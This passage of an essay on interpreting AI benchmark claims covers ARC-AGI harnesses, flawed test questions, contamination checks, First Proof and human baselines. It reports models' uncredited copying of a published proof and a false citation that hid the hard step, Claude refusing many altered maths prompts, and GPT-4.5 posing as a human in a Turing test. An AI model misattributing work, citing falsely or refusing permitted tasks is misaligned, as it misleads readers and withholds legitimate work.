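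The removal doesn't affect their most important result, which is that the models also mostly failed to get three pairs across in a boat for two, though this can be done in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually made a mistake after about four moves, even though it almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Neither of these objections applies here, because the puzzle is solvable and the answer is short. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles of this size in training. If so, the models' skill depended more on familiarity than we would expect if we called it "reasoning".

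Blocks World had a subtler flaw. The prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, but the checking software accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, so a model that followed the prompt may have done extra work that could not raise its score.

Lawsen asked four models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reports "very high accuracy" without giving the number of attempts. Lawsen describes them as the models Apple tested, but Apple's experiments included only one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles were probably in the training data. They add that a teacher who sets an integration exam isn't looking for answers that software could supply.

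The program suggests that a model knows the method, while the list of moves tests whether it can carry out the method for hundreds of steps without a mistake. The models of early 2025 couldn't do this, which is a real weakness but a narrower one than an inability to reason. These results don't show how current frontier models would do on the same puzzles.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error, and is scored on how many actions it uses compared with people. The first scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and diagnoses failures of understanding. Often a model noticed what a button did but didn't see how that could help it win, or completed one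 level without learning anything it could use on the next.

Commentators interpreted later low scores similarly. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the result "terribly low" and asked how a model able to train another model could lose at games that people beat fairly easily.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness began to drop the oldest messages. One of the two settings keeps the reasoning, and the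 other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them.

A model that loses its reasoning after every move will look much like one that can't learn from experience. That casts some doubt on ARC Prize's diagnosis but doesn't overturn it, because OpenAI reported this comparison only for Sol, not for the two models in the recordings.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups, using games that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet. The *standard harness* carries forward only the notes the model writes. The *provider adapter* keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize reports the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

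| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra generally needed a lot of reasoning to do well, although it strangely did better with none than with a little. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so luck may explain the small differences in the right-hand column, but it can't explain the gap between the columns. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

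The argument for treating 62.7% as the model's true score is that every company's model uses the same simple interface. ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to remember. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% came from an assembled system. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

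On the other reading, the standard harness disables part of the model. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, and customers can use them that way. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepts this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he told critics that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings open to every customer are fair if testers report them along with the cost.

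Chollet's distinction usefully separates giving a model a memory from giving it the answers. In an earlier ARC Prize test, according to Noqta, a harness that engineers had tuned to particular public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The engineers had evidently done much of the work of solving the first game. Astra's adapter contains nothing about any particular game, and it raised the score on games that aren't public.

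Astra's failures on the standard harness don't show that it can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, because it did so almost every time when it could remember its own thinking, scoring 99.9%. Its score of 62.7% on the standard harness measures how well it manages when it has to decide what to write down and loses everything else. Someone who follows Hendrycks and colleagues in treating added memory as a workaround will care more about the lower score. ARC Prize doesn't claim that either result makes Astra an AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

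### Broken questions pile up among the failures

Sometimes a test marks a correct answer wrong. A few bad questions hardly matter while models are weak, but they matter more as models improve.

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are broken, so that even a correct answer counts as wrong. The other 950 are sound.

| Sound questions the model solves | Real failures | Broken questions | Broken share of all failures |
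|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

In general, if a fraction b of the questions are broken and the model solves a fraction a of the sound ones, the broken share of its failures is

b / (b + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

Nearly all of the first model's failures are real mistakes by the model, but more than four in five of the last model's failures are due to errors in the test. So the better the model, the less a single failure shows about its abilities until someone has checked the question.

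SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and a model has to write a fix that passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. According to Useful Machines, these were 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected working fixes, so a model could fail these problems even if it had solved them.

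The problems known to be broken make up about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Their share is much higher among the problems OpenAI audited, at 59.4%, because OpenAI chose problems that models had failed. Even if all the other problems were sound, a programmer who always wrote working fixes might score only about 84%.

Auditing only the failures can also make models look more capable than they are, because corrections can raise a model's score but never lower it. Some tests may accept a fix that doesn't work, but those cases are counted as successes, which OpenAI's audit didn't cover. OpenAI did report that the frontier models it tested could reproduce original fixes written by human programmers, so some of their successes may have come from memory.

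OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and about 30% of the tasks had serious flaws, according to NeuronFeed. If every flaw had made its task impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model must therefore have passed some of the flawed tasks, whether because the tests were lenient or because it happened to write exactly what the tests required.

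Questions written by experts can contain errors too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the questions in FrontierMath, and a typical one would take a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it announced a new version in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru.

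Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all the models' scores rose after the correction, while their order stayed broadly the same. The old version had been a reasonable guide to which model was better at mathematics, but it had made all of them look worse than they were. If every error had made a problem's official answer wrong, the flawed problems would have made up about 59% of the failures even for a model that solved only half of the sound ones. The real share was probably lower, since an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer.

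When several strong models give the same "wrong" answer to a question, it is worth having an expert check the official answer. The models' agreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong, because models often share mistakes. But until someone has checked it, a critic can't safely present the question as one that AI is unable to answer.

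## When does a success show that an ability is present?

A right answer is good evidence of an ability only if a model without the ability would probably have got it wrong. Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a model has an ability, and a model with that ability would answer a question correctly 95% of the time. If the answer is widely available online, a model without the ability might be right 60% of the time, so a correct answer should raise the reader's confidence to only about 61%. If the question is new and a model without the ability would be right 5% of the time, a correct answer should raise the reader's confidence to 95%.

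A model can answer a question correctly without having the ability being tested. The answer may have been in its training data, something in the wording may give it away, or the developer may have trained the model on that question after it became famous. Researchers call reliance on giveaway cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans was reacting to small movements that his questioners made without realising it, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

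The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* describes a case from 2019. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension where guessing would score 50%. Each item gave a claim, a reason and two other statements, and the model had to pick the statement that made the argument work. Niven and Kao found that single words such as "not" predicted the right choice better than chance. When they showed BERT only the two statements, it still scored 71%. When they rebuilt the test so that these words no longer helped, its score fell to chance.

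*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which the researchers deleted the question from mathematical word problems. Some models still gave the expected answer, with the same reasoning as before. The researchers suspect that very similar problems were in the training data. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in BERT's case, because a model may be able to guess the missing question. If a problem lists how many eggs a farmer has, how many she eats and the price of the rest, there is really only one thing to ask. Deleting the question from newly written problems would show how often models can guess it.

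### One puzzle, changed in two ways

A *perturbation test* changes details of a known item to see whether the model's success survives. It works like this on a puzzle that many readers will have met:

1. Ask the original. "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?" Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The puzzle is so well known that a correct answer is almost worthless as evidence.
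2. Keep the structure and change the names and numbers. "A lamp and a bulb cost $2.60 together. The lamp costs $2 more than the bulb. How much does the bulb cost?" The answer is 30 cents.
3. Keep the wording and change the structure. "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1. How much does the ball cost?" The ball now costs 10 cents, and the famous answer is wrong.

| Original | New names and numbers | New structure | Likely explanation |
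|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model works from the question in front of it |
| Right | Wrong | Says "5 cents" | It has memorised the answer |
| Right | Right | Says "5 cents" | It has learned the method but applies it to anything that looks like the puzzle |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The new numbers may have caused a slip, so try more versions |

The restructured puzzle is easier than the original, so difficulty can't explain a wrong answer. But the model may have treated the missing words as a misprint and answered the original puzzle, as a person might. A tester can check for this by reading the model's explanation, or by stating in the prompt that the wording is deliberate.

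*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) combines edits that change the meaning of a test item with paraphrases that don't. A model that reasons should change its answer after the edits and keep it after the paraphrases. A model that has memorised the item may do the opposite.

### Fresh copies of a school mathematics test

GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI suspected that models had been trained on many of its problems, so they had people write about 1,200 new ones of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of the old ones. The scores of the frontier models of the time barely dropped.

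A small drop doesn't mean that a model had memorised little. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the old problems and solves the rest, like all the new ones, at a rate a. Its score on the old problems is m + (1 − m)a, so the drop is

m(1 − a).

A model that scores 80% on the old problems and 72% on the new ones would have memorised about 29% of the old ones. A model that solves 95% of new problems could have memorised the entire old test and would still drop only 5 points. The GSM1k results therefore show that whether frontier models had seen GSM8K hardly mattered, because they could also solve problems they hadn't seen, but the results don't rule out that the models had seen it.

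GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, was written by Apple researchers, some of whom later worked on *The Illusion of Thinking*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version and tended to fall when the numbers changed. They also added irrelevant remarks to problems. One problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five were "a bit smaller than average", and some models subtracted those five. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when such remarks were added, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, one of the best models at the time.

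Developers have since replaced all of these models, but researchers still found the same weakness in 2025. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) started from 25 well-known logic puzzles and made 149 altered versions with different solutions. The models it tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, partly because they recalled the original solutions. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models worked examples of the new rules. Even the strongest models it tested sometimes gave the answer from ordinary arithmetic.

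By April 2026, frontier models handled at least one kind of change much better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from two years of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Most of the frontier models lost little accuracy. The exception was Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts, and a refusal is weak evidence about mathematical ability. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

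But these alterations didn't change the answers, so a model that recognised a 2024 problem despite the noise and remembered its answer would pass. The result is therefore better evidence that frontier models can read messy text than that they aren't relying on memory.

Changes to a problem's structure are more informative. In the tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes missed such a change in Li and colleagues' car-wash questions, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 caught every impossible problem in Yang and Wang's engineering test. The tasks are too different for a comparison of these results to measure progress, but the second result would be hard to explain if the newest models simply repeated the usual solution to any problem that looked familiar.

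### Do developers patch famous failures?

When a new model gets a notorious question right, critics often suspect that the developer trained it on that question. Companies are able to do this. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, describes how about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts and ranked the model's attempts. Most of the prompts came from customers. A question that many people had used to show GPT-3's failings could easily have been among them, though that doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI chose it deliberately.

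Anthropic has openly made a similar correction. It publishes the standing instructions that its chat app gives to Claude. In February 2025, those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included numbering each letter when counting letters, and quoting every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it in case the puzzle was a new variant. Miscounting letters and missing changes to familiar puzzles were both well-known failures. The instructions name no particular puzzle, so they should help with unpublished variants too. They applied only in the app, so a tester using the same model through Anthropic's programming interface could have got a different result.

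No such record exists for most famous failures. Companies rarely publish their training data, so a critic can't show that it included a particular question, and the company can't easily prove otherwise. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Chatbot Arena data raised one score and little else. That result makes narrow fixes more plausible but doesn't show that any company has made one.

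Unpublished variants are a better way to test whether the ability is present. When a failure becomes famous, a tester writes several sets of related questions, keeps them private, and runs them on the current model and again on its successor. For the car-wash question, one set could keep the same catch with new details, such as whether to drive or walk to a tyre shop to have the tyres changed. Another could move the catch to an unrelated scene, such as whether somebody going next door in the rain to have her glasses adjusted should leave them at home to keep them dry. A control set would have no catch, like Li and colleagues' gift-card question.

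The scores below are invented, to show what to look for.

| Questions | Old model | New model, trained on the famous question | New model, trained on look-alikes | New model, generally better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The famous one | 20% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Same catch, new details | 20% | 25% | 95% | 95% |
| Same catch, unrelated scene | 40% | 40% | 45% | 90% |
| No catch | 95% | 60% | 60% | 95% |

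The tester needs the unrelated scenes to distinguish training on look-alikes from general improvement. Developers can easily generate thousands of look-alikes, so a test that only changes a few details of the famous question can't rule out such training. The control set shows whether a model has only learned to say "drive". Claude Opus 4.6 showed some of that pattern in Li and colleagues' test, but without results from an earlier model, nobody can tell whether training on the famous question caused it.

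If a model used to give dangerous advice about a particular medicine and no longer does, its users are better off however the developer fixed it. But the fix shouldn't count as evidence of better medical judgement until the model also does well on medicines that nobody complained about.

### Three ways to keep questions unseen

One way to avoid contamination is to use questions written after the model's *training cut-off*, the date on which its training data ends. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes RealMath as taking its questions from papers posted after the cut-offs of the models it tests. OpenConjecture, the source of the 200 random conjectures discussed earlier, also uses recent papers. A model cannot have memorised a paper posted after its cut-off, but it may have already seen the paper's ideas, which may be decades old. The protection is also temporary,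 because the next model's training data may include the paper. RealMath's makers therefore plan to refresh its questions.

Another way is to keep the questions private, as with FrontierMath and IMProofBench. Private questions can stay useful for years, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. For example, OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and outside mathematicians couldn't check the benchmark's problems for errors. Testing a company's model also usually means sending the company the questions. When Abouzaid and colleagues tried out their own questions, they switched off the option to share data for training. By their reading of the terms, Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30.

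The third way is to publish the questions and withhold the solutions until a set date. Everyone can then see what the models had to do and check the grading afterwards. But people can help the models before the deadline, a solution may already exist unnoticed, and each set of questions can be used only once. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, had all three problems in 2026.

### First Proof

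In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues posted ten questions that had come up in their own research. Each had an unpublished proof of roughly five pages or less. They kept the answers encrypted until 13 February, about a week later, and anyone could try the questions with any system. The organisers didn't formally grade the results, and called the round an experiment, not a benchmark.

The organisers' own tests with GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced essentially correct answers to two of the ten questions. One of these answers, to a problem in numerical linear algebra, was more efficient than the solution Tamara Kolda had prepared. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an earlier paper, which the model hadn't cited. The organisers had meant to keep the proofs private, but Martin Hairer had once put a very short sketch of the proof for another question on his homepage.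 GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.

OpenAI tried the questions on an internal model that was still in training. The company first thought that six of the model's proofs were probably correct, then withdrew one. OpenAI researcher James Lee said the model could solve two problems at the start and, by the company's own estimate, at least three more as training went on. The answers were encrypted for nearly all of that time, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Human help is harder to rule out as an explanation, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked for clearer proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI disclosed all this and said that the process fell short of a controlled evaluation. Nature noted that nobody could independently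 check how much help any of the February systems had received.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves for the next round, *First Proof Second Batch*. Each system got ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human input. Contributors had agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data. In preliminary tests with providers that kept no data, several models solved none of the ten. The organisers dropped two other candidate problems because the answers followed quickly from existing papers, which is a milder filter than dropping every problem a model can solve.

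Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions, at least two per solution, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers told the experts not to grade a correct proof below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

The October round allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that the scale ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A wrong answer could therefore score lower than no answer.

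| System | Correct in June | Correct in October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness using several models | 6 of 10 ($3,186) | 9 of 10 ($1,888) |
| OpenAI's model without a harness | 5 of 10 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, $117) | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, $36) |
| UCLA's Moonshot harness | 5 of 10 ($4,799) | Not tested |
| Princeton's Momus harness | 1 of 10 (about $1,014) | Not tested |
| MerLean, a harness using GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not tested | 4 of 10 |
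| Anthropic's Siege, using Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 10, with 5 not attempted |
| Humanize, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | Not tested | 0 of 10 (about $2,000) |

ProofCouncil produced nothing for one June problem because of server errors at OpenAI. This is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system a score of "six or seven", and why First Proof (2026) counts its score of nine in October as an improvement of only two. Momus also had technical trouble, so its score may understate its ability.

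Ten problems are too few to detect small improvements. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both had a 60% chance of solving any given problem, the newer model would still solve at least two more than the older one about a quarter of the time. The two rounds also used different problems. But the gap between nine and zero in October is much too large to be luck.

### Right, but whose idea?

Richard Schwartz posed the second problem in the June round of First Proof. He had recently settled a question about the shortest strip of paper that makes a Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist, which had been open for almost 50 years. His problem was a variant that nobody could solve just by quoting his theorem. Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, while somebody who didn't might need years. He added that he would be "wildly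 impressed" by a correct proof that didn't resemble his own.

Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, with the same terms and the same labels B, T, D and H, but didn't cite it. UCLA's system did much the same, though it cited two older papers on the subject. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but not for the half of the argument it had taken from him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author who did this would have been flagged for plagiarism.

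The systems had a real ability, since adapting a difficult proof to a new setting takes considerable skill. But Schwartz expected as much of a good graduate student who had his paper. Without his statement and referees who knew his work, a reader could have taken the proofs as evidence that AI could solve a problem that had been open for half a century. Withholding the solution to the variant kept the exact answer from the systems, but the most important ideas were already in print.

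False citations could also hide a failure. On a problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's own papers for a theorem that the paper doesn't contain. That theorem was essentially what the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was easy. The referees rejected the proof, but a reader who trusted the citation might have missed the error.

Proof-checking software wouldn't help with Schwartz's problem, because the proofs were correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that mathematicians also need a systematic way to assess whether a proof is new. For now, that assessment depends on experts who know the literature, and they do sometimes judge a proof to be original. For example, ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about random processes used a different approach from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

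The referees found missing or incorrect citations in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten June solutions. In October they judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

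## What are "human-level" results compared with?

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test that a model takes. Without one, a claim of "human-level" performance rests on a guess about how people would do. Even with a baseline, the phrase could mean that a model matches the average person in the group, the best person, or everyone's correct answers combined. On one well-known test, the average person scored 60%, while the group's combined score was 100%.

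### Two human scores for one test

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that ARC Prize published before the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids, each paired with the grid that a hidden rule turns it into. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, its table of scores listed two human scores, 60% for the "average" and 100% for "at least 2 humans".

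For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested puzzles on 407 people in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. They paid participants $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. They kept a puzzle after this testing only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries.

The 100% therefore results from how the puzzles were selected. ARC Prize dropped the puzzles that fewer than two people could solve, so the group was bound to get a perfect score on the rest. Humanity's Last Exam did the reverse, keeping the questions that models got wrong. ARC Prize had a good reason for its rule, which was to ensure that people could solve every puzzle. But the 100% doesn't mean that any one person solved all the puzzles, or could have.

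A puzzle can pass this screen even if most people would fail it. If a share p of people can solve a puzzle and ten people try it independently, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

A puzzle that 60% of people can solve will pass 99.8% of the time, and one that 30% can solve will pass 85% of the time. Even a puzzle that only 10% can solve will pass 26% of the time.

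The reported human average also varies. Besides the 60% in the launch table, Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of all 13,405 attempts, which included attempts at puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped. They also give 66% when they pool the attempts and 75% when they average puzzle by puzzle. All of these figures may understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they had reason to skip hard puzzles, but looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt.

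A single model's score should be compared with the average person's score. The 100% figure pools people's results, so it should be compared with a pooled score for machines, which can be much higher than any single program's score. In a 2020 contest on the first version of ARC, the best program solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one program.

The choice of human baseline matters for any system that scores between 60% and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. It hardly mattered in May 2025, when the best models scored 3%, but some systems have since reached that range. ARC Prize offered its grand prize for a score above 85%, which is far above the average tester's score but well below the "human" 100%. Readers can also easily misunderstand where the 100% came from. The Decoder attributed it to "a panel of 10 experts", but the testers weren't experts and no fixed panel took the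 whole test.

ARC-AGI-3 has the same two kinds of human score. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", again because at least two people beat each one. But the same page lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and people finished the game in only 145 (42%) of them. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 12 finished one of the hardest.

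ARC Prize originally based the human baseline for efficiency on each level on the second-best player's action count. One lucky run could set that standard, so ARC Prize switched to the median player. Players who never finished a level have no action count for it, so the median presumably describes only those who finished.

A score of 100% now means beating every level at least as efficiently as the median player. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the harness that preserved its reasoning. Most plays in the human study ended without a win, so a reader who saw Astra's score next to "humans: 100%" might wrongly think that it had only just about caught up with ordinary people. The 42% isn't an exact comparison either, because Astra played different games, which ARC Prize keeps private.

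### Whom did GPT-4 beat on the bar exam?

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out who those test takers were.

OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The closest match Martínez found was an unofficial conversion chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February are trying again after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-timers. Martínez compared GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 with the scores of four groups.

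| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez estimates that 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and that 62% score below GPT-4. Of the 69% who pass, the share who score below GPT-4 is therefore

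(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%.

The abstract gives the 48th percentile, which matches the same calculation for a score of 300. The estimates for first-timers and for those who passed also assume that scores follow a bell curve, so a difference of a few points is not a concern.

GPT-4 could still pass, because its score of 298 is above 270 whoever else takes the exam. But the claim that it did better than nine in ten aspiring lawyers holds only against a group made up mostly of people who had already failed. Compared with people who had just qualified, GPT-4 was a little below the middle overall and near the bottom on essays. The people who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

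Martínez also had doubts about the score. When he repeated the multiple-choice part, 75.6% of answers were correct, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But the original essay graders had no official marking guide, reported no training in bar-exam grading, and at first knew which essays GPT-4 had written. These problems make the essay percentiles in every row less reliable.

The prompt also affected GPT-4's ranking. Its multiple-choice score was at the 64th percentile of first-timers when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and at the 87th when the prompt included detailed instructions and worked examples. That 23-point difference is larger than the 16-point difference between the February group and the first-timers.

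GPT-4 is long out of date, and a new model's score on this exam would need a new calculation. But the headline would have the same problem if a company again reported a percentile without naming the comparison group.

### Passing for a person

Chen and colleagues cite Jones and Bergen's finding, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

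In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which one was human. The conversations lasted at most five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart.

To get this result, Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. The character used some slang, left out full stops, and usually answered in fewer than five words. When GPT-4.5 was told to convince the judge that it was human but was given no persona, it won only 36% of its games.

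| System | Wins with online judges | Wins with student judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 76% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with the persona | 65% | 45% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 42% | 28% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 25% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen had picked this persona and these models because they did best in a pilot with five prompts and seven models. This selection doesn't inflate the 73%, because they measured it afterwards in new games and had registered their hypotheses in advance. But the result applies to a system they had prepared for the test.

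The choice of judges mattered for Llama, which clearly beat the humans when online workers were judging but won slightly less than half the time when students were. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because students could ask each other about campus life. The researchers didn't recruit expert judges or pay judges for correct answers, and either might have lowered the programs' scores.

I think most readers who see ELIZA's score would conclude that winning this game is very weak evidence of general competence. ELIZA follows simple rules, yet it did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write programs and answer questions on thousands of subjects. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

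The persona helped GPT-4.5 partly by hiding what it could do. Its instructions included playing someone without "expansive world knowledge", and judges who picked a player as the human because it didn't know something tended to be right. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk.

Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the program has to seem more human than a real person who is trying just as hard. They also see no important difference between a model that needs a persona prompt and one that its developer has trained to behave that way. Both points are fair if the claim is that GPT-4.5 *can* pass for a person in a short chat. The experiment is strong evidence for that, and Chen and colleagues mainly use it to support a claim about basic conversation. But Jones and Bergen call it a test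 of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

Real people don't always pass a Turing test. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Jones and Bergen (2024) report in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge talked to only one player. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for humans 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore scored 13 points below people, whereas the gap would have been 46 points if people had scored 100%.

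### How testers collect human scores

These cases aren't unusual. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that human baselines often rely on small groups or on whoever was easiest to recruit. Testers also gave people and models different questions, and didn't report how uncertain the human scores were.

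The first ARC test had at least two of these problems. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the human result on the test's private puzzles came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. Two nearly perfect scores are not enough to estimate the range of human ability. ARC Prize's launch table also gave an average human score of 64.2%, but that came from public puzzles, while most of the AI scores beside it came from a different set. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7%, which was well above or well below human level depending on which human score it was compared with.

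Leaving out the uncertainty can be just as misleading. If two of 12 players finish a game, the share of all such players who could finish it might be from about 2% to 48%.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, a company should disclose the number of people in its human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. If it has no human baseline, it should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

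Romero and colleagues propose something much more ambitious, which is to compare models with the whole population of the world. If a share p of all people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is

L = −log_B(p),

where B is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. With B = 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer has a difficulty of 2, and one that only one in 1,000 can answer has a difficulty of 3. Scores on very different tests would then have a common scale.

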